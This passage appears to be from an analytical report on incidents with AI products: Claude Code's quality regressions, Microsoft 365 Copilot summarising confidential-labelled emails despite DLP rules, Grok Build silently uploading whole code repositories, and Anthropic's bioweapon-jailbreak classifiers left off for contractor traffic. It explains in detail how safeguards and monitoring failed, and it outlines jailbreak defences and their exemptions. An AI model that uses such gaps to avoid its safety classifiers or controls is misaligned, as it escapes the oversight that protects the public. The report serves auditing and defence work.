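Customers who called the models directly through the API were unaffected. The complaints were "grounded in real problems" (Willison, 2026), but those problems were in the harness, not the models.

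Reasoning effort controls how long Claude thinks before it answers. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic made medium the default and explained the change in a dialog box. It knew from the tests that results would be slightly worse, but it misjudged how much users would mind. It added several notices showing how to change the setting, but most people stayed on medium. After more complaints, Anthropic restored high effort as the default. It now uses an even higher setting for Opus 4.7.

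The change to idle sessions contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps a record of the model's earlier reasoning so that Claude can see why it made each edit. To save time and cost, Anthropic also keeps recently processed text in a temporary cache. The cached text is gone after an hour of inactivity, so Claude has to process the whole conversation again when the user sends another message. Resuming a 900,000-token conversation could use up a significant share of a subscriber's allowance, according to Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (InfoQ, *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, 2026). Engineers therefore decided to delete the older reasoning once, when the user came back.

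Instead, the software deleted Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but increasingly lost track of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd decisions. If someone sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even its reasoning from the current turn. The deletions also made the cached text useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users used up their allowances faster than expected.

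The bug got past several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, starting with the second message after the session resumed, so a test that sent just one message would have shown the intended behaviour. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One, on message queues, ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested public versions.

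The same mistake could break a data commitment. Suppose a customer lets a provider keep one message for debugging, but the software applies that permission to the rest of the session. The provider would store every later message, and the answers would look normal. To catch this, a test has to continue for several messages after the permission should have ended.

The system prompt edit was meant to make Opus 4.7 less wordy, but it also applied to two older models. It set limits of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests showed no decline. During the investigation, engineers used a wider set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one, a method called ablation. One evaluation showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and engineers then removed the limits.

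### Why the investigation took weeks

Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March, soon after it lowered the default effort. At first it could not distinguish them from the usual variation in user feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. Many employees used a version of Claude Code built for testing new features, so their experience was poor evidence about the public version.

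The overlap also made the problems harder to tell apart. In early April, one programmer might have had both the lower effort setting and the missing reasoning, while a colleague who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle had neither. The length limits arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, so users could easily blame the new model. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the missing reasoning.

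Automated review might have caught the reasoning bug earlier. Anthropic later gave its code-review tool the original changes and all the code they interacted with. The tool found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. However, Anthropic already knew the change was faulty when it ran this test, and it does not report how many false alarms the tool would raise on sound changes.

### Users' complaints and Anthropic's answers

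Users objected to Anthropic's handling of both episodes as well as to the faults. In *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic said on 9 September 2025 that it had resolved two faults and that the longer-running one had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. It did not mention that this share had peaked at 16%. Three days later it updated the account to add Opus 3 to the affected models. It also denied ever deliberately lowering quality because of demand, and thanked users for the detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

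A developer complained in *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) that users had known about the problem long before the company admitted it. In *Anthropic full postmortem*, Kellogg (2025) appreciated the detail in the company's full postmortem but called it "the minimum level of transparency". Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, apologised on LinkedIn.

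Users supplied much more evidence in 2026. Stella Laurenzo, an AI executive at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, Laurenzo found that Claude had begun to edit code sooner, after less research, and to reason less deeply. These symptoms fit the faults Anthropic later confirmed, though its postmortem does not verify every claim in the analysis.

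Cherny, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that a recent change hid the model's reasoning from users without reducing it, and that this had probably distorted the analysis. He called medium effort a "sweet spot" for most users and explained how to raise it. When people reported problems even at high effort, he asked them to submit examples. The bug that deleted reasoning was still active at the time, so it may have caused some of those problems regardless of the effort setting. One user said they had lost perhaps a day and learned of the lower default only after the quality of Claude's work collapsed, which suggests that the dialog box did not reach everyone. Under another of Cherny's posts, users objected that the team had closed Laurenzo's report while discussing a possible reasoning fault only on the forum.

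Some users told journalists and wrote on social media that they felt "gaslit" by Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company had first implied that users were largely to blame, and later said some of the changes were for their benefit. Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been transparent. It told Nolan that the faults had "specific technical causes" and that the postmortem documented them in full.

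LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argued that developers need information during an incident, and that explaining it several weeks later is not enough. "Silence" is too strong, since Anthropic had announced the effort change and Cherny was answering questions in public. But forum replies are easy to miss, and users had no official account of the missing reasoning until late April.

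Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had made Claude think less to save money. The company acknowledged to Nolan that demand had strained its infrastructure, but denied degrading its models on purpose. All three changes were meant to reduce how much text Claude processed or wrote, so they would have saved computing power if they had worked as planned. That fits both the users' theory and Anthropic's explanation that it wanted to shorten waits and make allowances last longer.

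Outside measurements do not establish how large the decline was. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality. That figure combines defects, security problems and task completion, so it is not comparable with Anthropic's 3% figure, which comes from one evaluation. Veracode, another security company, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Veracode compared models, so its results are little help in determining what changed in Claude Code between March and April.

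### What Anthropic changed afterwards

Before it published the 2025 postmortem, Anthropic had already switched to exact token ranking and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. There is less public evidence about the continuous evaluations and debugging tools it promised. The company says that in 2026 it could immediately confirm that its API and the software running the models were unaffected, which may reflect better monitoring of those layers. The new faults were in the product built on top of them, and Anthropic's evaluations had again missed the problems users saw.

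Anthropic promised further changes in April 2026:

- More employees would use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public.
- Engineers would run a broad set of evaluations, separately for each model, on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. They would also keep measuring the effect of individual lines.
- Instructions written for one model would apply only to that model.
- Any change that might reduce intelligence would get a longer trial period, more evaluations and a gradual release.
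- The code-review tool would be able to examine related code in other repositories.

By then the company had built tools to make prompt changes easier to review and had opened an account on X to explain product decisions. It gave no target for the share of employees who would use the public version and no minimum length for the trial period, so outsiders cannot easily check those promises.

One user claimed that instructions to be brief remained in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them, according to InfoQ. The user quoted a request to be "short and concise", not the 25-word and 100-word limits, so Anthropic could have removed the limits and left a more general instruction in place.

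Anthropic has continued to publish a Claude Code changelog, which includes some changes to the model's instructions. In late 2026, for example, it listed new guidance on which typefaces Claude should treat as good defaults (Anthropic, 2026). Users can tell from such entries that an instruction changed, but not which evaluations Anthropic ran before releasing the change.

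## Microsoft 365 Copilot and emails marked confidential

In early 2026, a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, led it to summarise emails that customers had set rules to exclude. Claude's users had complained because they could see its answers getting worse, but this fault was harder to see because the summaries looked like any others.

### How the control works

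The control combines a sensitivity label with a data loss prevention (DLP) rule. The label is a tag, such as "Confidential", that someone attaches to an email or file. An administrator writes the DLP rule to limit what people and software may do with sensitive data. Here the rule is that Copilot must not process anything labeled Confidential.

Copilot answers a question about someone's work by searching the mail and files that person can open and passing relevant passages to a language model. The rule should remove labelled items before the model receives them. According to Microsoft's documentation, an excluded item may still appear in the answer's citations, but Copilot does not access its content or use it in the response.

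Tony Redmond, who writes about Microsoft 365 for administrators, tried this with an email about a fictitious "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content (*Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*, Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026).

The documentation also lists gaps. The rule does not cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025, DLP cannot scan files users upload with a prompt, and a changed rule can take four hours to reach Copilot. Copilot would therefore break Microsoft's promise by summarising a labelled email sent last week, but not by summarising one from 2024.

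### Incident CW1226324

Customers began reporting on 21 January 2026 that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential. Microsoft issued advisory CW1226324 on 3 February. It blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected.

Microsoft's engineers identified the code issue and began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the problem, according to a log of alerts described in The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*. The fix took more than two weeks to spread. On 20 February, Microsoft said the fix had reached most of the affected environments, TechInformed reported. Microsoft also told journalists that it had deployed a "configuration update" worldwide, but it has not explained how that update corrected a code issue.

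Few people noticed the advisory at first. It described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", which could mean only that the summaries were poor. Some administrators understood it. On 12 February, Banerjee (2026) asked on Microsoft's support forum, in *If emails marked with sensitivity labels can become available to Copilot*, how vulnerable the company's other protections were. The news site BleepingComputer reported the fault on 18 February, four weeks after the first complaints.

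According to the log, Microsoft began deploying the fix two weeks before BleepingComputer's report. It is therefore unlikely that Microsoft hurried the fix only after the press took notice, as Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization* suggested. Microsoft took much longer to tell customers plainly what had happened than to start fixing it.

### Who was affected

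Microsoft has not said how many customers the fault affected or how many emails Copilot processed. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, Microsoft contacted some affected customers to check that the fix worked and classed the incident as an advisory, a category that usually indicates limited scope. Redmond's organisation was on the affected list, but it had received the fix by the time he tested.

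England's National Health Service (NHS) posted the notice on a support dashboard for its staff, which suggested that the NHS had been affected. The NHS told the BBC that any drafts or sent emails Copilot processed would remain with their creators, and that patient information had not been exposed, according to GMX's *Microsoft acknowledges its AI-powered workplace assistant mistakenly accessed and summarised confidential emails*. This statement covers who saw the emails, but not whether Copilot processed any about patients.

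The NHS had enabled Copilot Chat for everyone on its shared email system. Its staff page, *Introduction to M365 Copilot Chat*, describes the tool as drawing on the web and uploaded files. The fault was in the "work" tab, which searches a person's own mail, so the number of staff with Copilot Chat is a poor estimate of how many were exposed.

The start date is also uncertain. A week after the advisory, Microsoft marked the incident as ongoing since 21 January. The Stack could not establish whether that date was when a faulty update went out or when customers first complained. Redmond asked for a post-incident report covering whether the flaw had always existed. If it had, Copilot could have been processing labelled sent mail since mid-2025, when Microsoft extended the rule to email.

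### Permission to read and permission to process

Microsoft said in its defence that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This is probably true, because the emails were in the user's own Sent Items and Drafts, and Copilot searches with the permissions of the person asking. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries inside organisations, but no report describes this happening.

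The defence covers only one of two promises:

- **Access:** if Copilot uses message m to answer user u, then u has permission to read m.
- **Processing:** if Copilot passes message m to the model, then no customer rule excludes m.

Suppose a lawyer sends an email labelled confidential and later asks Copilot to summarise the week's correspondence. The lawyer may read the email, so Copilot keeps the access promise, but it breaks the processing promise as soon as it passes the text to the model. If Copilot instead showed the lawyer an unlabelled email from a stranger's mailbox, it would break only the access promise.

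Microsoft's documentation makes the same distinction. Users need permission to see an item before it can appear in a response, and administrators can then use the DLP rule to exclude items from processing. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* therefore called the company's defence true but beside the point. Microsoft's statement partly concedes this by admitting that Copilot did not exclude protected content as intended. The statement also says that data protection policies "remained intact", which is true only in the sense that the settings had not changed.

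Permissions are also a weak substitute for a processing rule. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reports that many organisations let employees open far more than they need. A forgotten salary file does little harm while nobody looks for it, but Copilot can find it in seconds. Overbroad permissions played no obvious part in this incident, which involved people's own mail, but relying on permissions would be much less reassuring if a DLP rule failed on shared files.

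### When processing alone matters

The breach would have been minor for some customers. A company might label emails mainly to discourage forwarding, and an employee who asked Copilot about their own draft would learn nothing new. Microsoft says it does not use these interactions to train models.

But processing can create another copy. CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails* reports that Microsoft stores Copilot's prompts and responses in encrypted form, with citations to the material behind each response, and that a customer's administrators can search them. A summary of a confidential email could therefore end up in a store that the sender didn't know about and that different people can search. The NHS had told staff on its page that Copilot Chat "does not store data", which seems inconsistent with that account.

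The copy may also contain text written by other people. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent messages presumably include whole threads. For example, a doctor's one-line reply may include a patient's history quoted below it.

Regulated customers may also have made their own promises that depend on the rule. Suppose a client forbids its law firm to use AI on a case, and the firm complies by labelling every email about it. If Copilot summarises one of those emails, the firm has broken its promise, even if only the responsible lawyer reads the summary. A hospital could have a similar problem with its data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks of handling personal data. NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* recommends an assessment for organisations that use Copilot on such data, and encourages them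 to confirm which data sets Copilot may use. An assessment that relied on labels to keep patient emails out of Copilot would have been wrong while the fault lasted.

European data protection law generally requires a supplier to process personal data only on the customer's documented instructions. A DLP rule that excludes labelled mail is arguably such an instruction, and Microsoft's documentation lists excluding personal data covered by that law as an example use. Whether breaking the rule also triggers a duty to notify anyone depends on the contract and the regulator.

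### One rule, many retrieval paths

When someone sends a labelled email, one copy goes to the recipient's inbox and another stays in the sender's Sent Items. During the incident, Copilot would have excluded the inbox copy but could have summarised the sent copy. The label and the rule were the same, so the difference must have come from how Copilot retrieved or checked items in each folder. Microsoft has not published the faulty code, so it is unclear whether each folder had its own check or a shared check failed to receive some labels.

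Microsoft built the control in stages, so it had many paths to check. The first version, in March 2025, covered documents in Copilot Chat (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat*, 2025). In June, Microsoft (2025) announced that the control would cover email. Another extension covered Copilot inside the Office apps, according to Petri's *Microsoft Extends DLP Protection for Copilot Across Office Apps*.

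The day after BleepingComputer's report, Microsoft announced that it would extend the DLP policies that block Copilot to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever customers store them, and it later scheduled the change for mid-April (Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026)). Copilot had looked up a file's label from its web address, which did not work for files on a user's own computer, so the Office program now supplies the label. A test of the old method provides little evidence that the new one works, even though the administrator's rule has not changed.

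Microsoft plans a separate control for Cowork, a newer Copilot feature, in January 2027, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026). The control will exclude files and emails that Microsoft's software has already classified as sensitive, even if nobody has labelled them.

Six mail folders, five apps and two ways of writing an email (desktop and web) already give 60 combinations. Microsoft needs to test each one whenever it changes a search index, an app or the rule itself. Redmond found it odd that tests had missed Sent Items, since sent confidential messages normally end up there.

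A provider can reduce this work by putting one check immediately before the model, where text from every path has to pass. The check would block any passage with an excluded label, whatever folder it came from. But if a search component drops the label, the check can't distinguish a confidential email from an ordinary one. A safer design would separate "no label" from "label unknown" and block text whose label is unknown, though this would sometimes exclude harmless material. Engineers would still have to test that each path delivers the label.

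### A test that customers could run

Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, advises customers to test for themselves how Copilot handles confidential content. They don't need access to Microsoft's code to do it. A customer could turn Redmond's Project Bunny message into a daily check, much like the planted strings that a provider can search for in its own logs:

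1. Create a test account with the same licence and rules as ordinary staff. Put a labelled message in each folder, including Inbox, Sent Items, Drafts, Archive and Deleted Items. Actually send one message and leave another unfinished, because copying a message into a folder may not follow the same path.
2. Give each message a different invented fact, such as a budget of £48,213 for "Project Heron". If Copilot reveals the figure, the customer knows which folder it came from. The figure should be in the body of the email, since Copilot may show the subject line in a citation.
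3. As a control, put an unlabelled message with its own invented fact in each folder. Copilot should be able to report these.
4. Ask Copilot for each budget every day, without including the figure in the question. A citation is acceptable, but the figure is not.
5. Repeat the questions in every app where staff use Copilot.

With five folders, this takes ten questions a day in each app. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) adds a useful step for new rules, asking the same question before and after switching the rule on. A customer running the daily test in January would probably have found the fault within days of it reaching the test account. Microsoft's advisory came 13 days after the first complaints.

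A single answer that omits the planted figure is weak evidence that the rule works, because Copilot can respond differently to the same question. If the rule has failed and Copilot reveals the figure 30% of the time, the chance that it withholds the figure every time when asked once a day for seven days is 0.7^7, or about 8%.

Microsoft's DLP alerts can't replace this test. Administrators can turn them on for each policy, but an alert is triggered only when a rule matches something. If Copilot never applies the rule to Sent Items, there may be no alert, and the dashboard would look the same as on a day when there was nothing to match.

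### What the test would miss

The test checks Copilot's answers, but Microsoft's promise is about what Copilot processes. If Copilot sent a labelled email to the model and the answer didn't mention the figure, the customer's test would still pass. Only Microsoft can observe what text enters the model.

A test that uses only one account can also miss a fault that affects only some servers or users. Microsoft rolled out its fix gradually, and a faulty update could spread the same way, so a large customer should put test accounts in several regions and departments. The test would still miss a fault in shared mailboxes or attachments if the customer had put no test content there.

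The test also can't stop a bad update. Vasil Michev, a volunteer moderator, told Banerjee that nothing can protect customers' data from a provider's code changes, and suggested that worried customers consider managing their own encryption keys. That may not have helped here, since Copilot can only work with encrypted mail if Microsoft's service can decrypt it. A customer that finds a leak can switch Copilot off until Microsoft fixes the leak. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research company Gartner, told the BBC that organisations would normally do this with an immature feature, but that the hype around AI makes it nearly impossible.

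Testing with planted messages also doesn't show which real emails Copilot processed before the test began. Administrators could search the stored responses for citations to labelled emails, but Copilot may cite an email that the rule has correctly excluded. Someone would have to compare each response with the cited email to see whether any of its content had got through. Audit logs might narrow the search, but GRIP's *Copilot chatbot read and summarized confidential emails says Microsoft* reports that critics had already faulted Copilot in September 2025 over a glitch that allowed false audit logs.

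## Grok Build's uploads of customers' code

Copilot's users had to infer from its answers what it had read, because their mail was already on Microsoft's servers. A coding tool works on files on the customer's own computer, so the customer can record what leaves the computer. In July 2026, the pseudonymous researcher cereblab recorded what version 0.2.93 of Grok Build sent and found that it was uploading whole projects, including files it had never opened (*What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, 2026).

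Grok Build is a coding tool from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX and also uses the names SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI in its documents. When a programmer types in a task, the tool reads files, sends text from them to xAI's model and makes the edits the model proposes. Any coding tool that uses a remote model must send it some code, but the uploads were separate from this traffic and could be far larger.

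### Recording the traffic

Grok Build encrypts what it sends, so an ordinary network monitor would show only addresses and volumes. The researcher read the contents with a proxy, a program that relays traffic between a computer and the internet:

1. The researcher told the computer to trust the proxy's security certificate. Grok Build accepted it, so the proxy could decrypt each request before passing it on.
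2. The proxy logged the address, size and response code of each request, and saved the contents of requests to xAI.
3. Each test file contained its own unique string, like the planted emails in the Copilot test. The passwords in the test files were fake.

One test used a 12 GB repository (a project folder and its history of changes) full of random data. Grok Build sent about 192 KB to the model in five requests. In the same session, it sent 5.10 GiB to a storage address, roughly 27,800 times as much data as the model received. Most of this was sent in 73 pieces of about 75 MB, and xAI's server accepted every piece. The researcher stopped the test while uploads were still running, so it does not show whether Grok Build would have uploaded all 12 GB.

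The uploads also continued after xAI started refusing the account's model requests because the account had used up its free allowance. The uploads were therefore not needed to produce an answer. Their destination, a Google Cloud storage area called "grok-code-session-traces", appeared in both the program's code and a list of files the program had prepared for upload.

### Recovering the planted file

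To find out what the uploads contained, cereblab ran a separate test on a real project. The researcher planted a file containing a unique string, then told Grok Build to reply "OK" and not to open any files. The tool uploaded a git bundle, a single file that holds a code repository and its history of changes. Running git's "clone" command on the captured bundle rebuilt the project, with 47 files and four saved sets of changes, including the planted file with its string intact. A test on a second, unrelated project gave the same result.

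An earlier test had missed this. The researcher had searched the captured requests for text from an unopened file and found none, but the search could not detect text inside the compressed storage uploads. Before that, the researcher had wrongly concluded that the large uploads were failing, after measuring less than 1 MB of outgoing data from one process. A separate process was sending the uploads, and the researcher later retracted the claim.

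Customers who want to repeat the check therefore need to record traffic from the whole machine and unpack what they capture. An alarm based on volume would catch the 12 GB case but not the small project, whose bundle was 152 KB, less data than the tool sent to the model in the 12 GB test.

Grok Build also sent passwords without masking them. When it read a settings file containing fake passwords, it sent them to the model and put a second copy in an archive for storage. Uploading the project's history adds to the risk, because the history still contains any password that a programmer saved in the project and later deleted.

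Other users found signs of the same behaviour. A commenter called wetlink, who had an identical copy of the program, reported that its local log listed 339 queued uploads from four repositories. In one session the "repository" was the user's entire home folder. A queued upload may never have been sent, so the log is weaker evidence than a capture. The Stack's *Grok Build uploaded entire code bases to SpaceXAI without telling users* also reports that two users said their logs showed what they believed were uploads of private repositories.

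The captures show that xAI received and stored the files, but not that anyone at xAI read them or trained a model on them, and the researcher does not claim either.

### What each setting controlled

Several settings had names that suggested control over the upload, but only some of them affected it.

| Setting | Who controls it | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| "Improve the model" | The user | Whether xAI may train on the data |
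| trace_upload_enabled | xAI, from its server | Whether the tool uploads records of a session |
| disable_codebase_upload | xAI, from its server, or the user, in a local file | Whether the tool uploads the repository |
| /privacy | The user | Whether xAI keeps coding data |
| ZDR | The team's administrator | Whether xAI keeps anything from the team's sessions |

Most people who wanted to keep their code on their computers would have tried turning off the "Improve the model" setting. The researcher had turned it off before the planted-file test, and the upload still went ahead. Grok Build also fetches settings from xAI's server, which still returned trace_upload_enabled as true when "Improve the model" was off. xAI may have kept its promise about training the whole time, but the setting did not control whether code left the user's computer.

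The uploads stopped on 13 July, shortly after the analysis came out, without anyone installing an update. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the researcher retested the same version six times and saw no storage requests. The server now returned disable_codebase_upload as true and trace_upload_enabled as false. Another developer, Peter Dedene, found the same disable_codebase_upload value on his account.

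After the disclosure, xAI recommended the /privacy command to users. cereblab recorded the tool's traffic and found that the command controls what xAI keeps but doesn't block what the tool sends. Later versions of the software also handle retention and uploading separately. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 5da6962e4adb* (2026), which describes an update of 28 July, /privacy opens a setting for retention and training but doesn't change trace_upload.

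### Why reviewing one version proves little

Companies often approve software by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the program file. If the file changes, so does the hash. But the copy of Grok Build that uploaded whole repositories and the copy that uploaded nothing on 13 July had the same hash. What the tool sent depended on four things:

uploads = f(program version, server settings, local settings, account).

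A review of the program establishes only the first of these. A traffic capture covers all four, but only for one account at one time. If a provider turned on collection for one day each month, a customer that recorded traffic on one random day a month would have about a 1 in 30 chance each month of catching it.

The remote switch let xAI stop the uploads without waiting for every user to install a new version, but xAI could restart them the same way. A separate analysis of version 0.2.99, which The Hacker News also describes, found that the upload code was still in the program and that only the server's setting kept it from running.

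Customers can depend less on the server by setting the switch locally. In wetlink's tests, putting disable_codebase_upload in the local configuration file blocked the repository upload even when other settings forced uploads on. For session records, which could include the contents of files the tool had read, Grok Build gave priority to the computer's environment variables, then the configuration file, then the server's setting.

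When testing these switches, wetlink at first wrongly announced that Grok Build ignored two entries in the configuration file, then published a correction. Environment variables left over on the test machine had been overriding the entries. The test script that wetlink then released reports a failure if it observes no upload decision, or if uploads are off only because the server has turned them off. This is a better standard than checking only that nothing is uploaded, because a server setting can change the next day.

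xAI offers companies a stronger version of the local switch. An administrator can pin settings in a protected file, and xAI's *Enterprise Deployments* promises that remote settings cannot override them. To use it against the uploads, though, an administrator had to know that they existed. A copy of the same page from 28 June, preserved in Tech Dev Notes' *pages/build/enterprise.md* (2026), divides the life of a session's data into six phases, and none of them includes a repository upload. It lists Google's storage address only as a backup source for downloading the tool.

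Blocking that address at the company firewall would not have been enough. In the 12 GB test, the uploads went through cli-chat-proxy.grok.com, which also carries requests to the model and which xAI lists as required. A firewall that filters by address can't block the uploads without also blocking the model requests. A company could instead use a proxy that decrypts traffic, which Grok Build supports, and allow only approved request paths. The proxy would then handle the company's code and passwords in readable form, so it would have to be well protected.

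### Was it a mistake or a design?

The upload itself was almost certainly deliberate. The program contained a component called "xai-data-collector", which cut large repositories into chunks and took snapshots before and after each turn. xAI also acknowledged that in the early beta "data retention was enabled by default for non-ZDR users" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*).

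It is less clear whether anyone at xAI decided that the tool should collect unopened files, full histories and home folders, or whether engineers wrote a general snapshot tool and never asked what it would pick up. Musk said that keeping some data helps with debugging. Gergely rejects this in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, a newsletter article for software engineers, arguing that password files and project histories are useless for debugging.

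That goes too far. An engineer reproducing an agent's mistake may need the files as they were at the time, and the git history too if the agent consulted it. Grok Build can run git's history command without asking, according to xAI's June documentation. But debugging does not explain why xAI needed this data from every ordinary user by default, or why it took gigabytes of files from a session in which the model had read none of them. Gergely suspects that a few engineers wanted to make debugging easier, which would fit a feature that was built carefully but with little thought about how much it collected.

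How a provider could catch such a problem depends on whether the uploads were intentional. If engineers meant the tool to upload repositories, their tests would pass when it did, and they would see nothing unusual in a staged rollout. Someone would have to compare the tool's traffic with what xAI had told its customers.

It is also not entirely clear what xAI had told customers. Its consumer policy said in broad terms that it used data to improve its models and that users could opt out. The researcher found no description of the repository upload in the installation script or quick-start guide, but did not search all of xAI's documentation. The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* reports a much stronger marketing claim, that "nothing from your codebase transmitted to xAI servers during a session". If xAI did say this, the claim was false even without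 the uploads, because the tool sends code to xAI's model in normal use.

xAI said it never retains trace or code data from business customers' teams with zero data retention (ZDR). The tests used consumer accounts, so they neither support nor contradict this claim. A capture of network traffic from a ZDR account would show whether the tool sent the repository, but not whether xAI discarded it on arrival. According to SpaceXSI's *Security*, xAI's API labels each response with the account's ZDR status, so a customer's software can check it automatically. Like the "ContentLogging" attribute that Microsoft's customers can check, this label shows only the account's setting, not whether data was actually retained.

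### Other coding tools

The Hacker News reports that two of Grok Build's rivals, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, sent no repository bundle in the researcher's tests. Google's Gemini tool sent none while idle, but it reached a usage limit before finishing a realistic task, so the evidence for it is weaker. All of these tools still send the files they open to a remote model.

Gergely writes that the major competitors have never violated users' trust in this way. The comparison covers only particular versions, accounts and days, as the original captures of Grok Build did, so it can't establish that they never have. But it shows that a coding agent can work without a copy of the whole repository. Cursor, a coding tool SpaceX now also owns, already had another way to search large projects. According to Gergely, it builds its index on the user's computer and sends numerical representations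 of the code to its server, which doesn't store the code itself.

### What publishing the source code settled

xAI released Grok Build's source code on 15 July, after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly needled Musk about the uploads. Willison counted 844,530 lines of code and found remnants of the upload system. One function for uploading session data now did nothing except return an error.

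The release had only one entry in its history, so readers could not see when engineers had added the uploads or what reasons they gave. The first published code also did not match the product people were using. Its version number was 0.1.220-alpha.4 until 16 July, when xAI updated it to 0.2.101, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 8adf9013a092* (2026). Even if the version numbers matched, a customer would need to build the program from the source and get a file identical to xAI's, or run its own build, to be sure its computers run the published code. Neither check would cover the code on xAI's servers, where the uploaded files went.

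Later versions also need testing. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build 1.0.20* (2026) describes a change xAI made in September to how Grok Build finishes uploading session records. When the tool runs a single task unattended, it now waits on exit for any pending uploads, for up to about 150 seconds, or longer if the user's settings allow. The release notes do not list what those records contain. They are a good reason to repeat the planted-file test, though they are not evidence that repository uploads have returned.

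xAI has improved its documentation. On 28 July it added Grok Build to its security FAQ, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026). The October version says that users will see a screen asking them to let xAI retain data to improve its product and model, and that they can change their choice later. Had Grok Build shown a screen like that from the start, with a plain description of the repository upload, there would have been much less for a researcher to discover.

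### Can anyone check the deletion?

Musk promised on 13 July that all user data uploaded until then would be "completely and utterly deleted". Two days later, xAI's announcement of the source release referred to "all retained data deleted" and also said the company was still deleting it. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) listed unanswered questions, including how many users the uploads had affected, how long xAI had kept the files, whether anyone had opened them, and how customers could verify that they were gone.

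Traffic capture can prove that a file left the customer's computer, but it cannot show whether xAI later deleted it, because deletion happens on xAI's machines and produces no traffic for the customer to record. Copies may also exist outside the original storage area, in backups or in data that engineers extracted for other work.

The upload system may offer a partial test of the deletion. The log from the 12 GB session includes a request to an address called "batch_exists", which cereblab describes as a check for duplicates. If xAI still ran that service, a customer could in principle use it to look for a file with unique contents, such as the planted one. A match would disprove the deletion, but the lack of one would show only that the index no longer listed the file.

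An outside auditor could do better by inspecting the storage area, its deletion records and its backups, but would still depend on xAI to disclose everywhere the data had gone. Proof of which software a server is running, like the proof Apple offers for Private Cloud Compute, would not help with copies that earlier software had made.

Fast deletion can also make it harder for customers to find out what was uploaded. A law firm or software contractor may need to tell its own clients which of their files xAI held. If xAI erases the files without keeping a list, the firm or contractor has only its own logs to work from. It would be better for the provider to send each customer a list of the uploaded repositories and dates before deleting anything.

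The Hacker News advises customers to replace every credential that Grok Build read or that appears in an uploaded project or its history. The old credentials then stop working, even if copies survive, but customers have no equivalent remedy for proprietary source code.

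## Anthropic's missing classifiers on contractor traffic

For eleven months in 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations between its models and about 50,000 contractors. The setting that caused this also turned off the records that would have revealed the problem. Nobody outside the company could have recorded the failure, unlike Grok Build's uploads, which were discovered because a user could record them.

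Anthropic disclosed the gap in its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page document published on 14 August. Most press coverage focused on another part of the report, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the gap in detail.

### The promise and its exemptions

The classifiers Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 are the first part of a three-part defence. They make it harder to jailbreak the model, that is, to word requests so that its safeguards fail. In the second part, other software and outside researchers look for jailbreaks that still succeed. In the third, engineers retrain the classifiers on similar examples. Anthropic added this defence to the model's existing training to refuse dangerous requests.

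In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since 8 July, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" these protections. The policy also allows trusted users to be exempted from the classifiers, subject to access controls. For example, someone whose job is to attack the model may need to see how it answers without a classifier.

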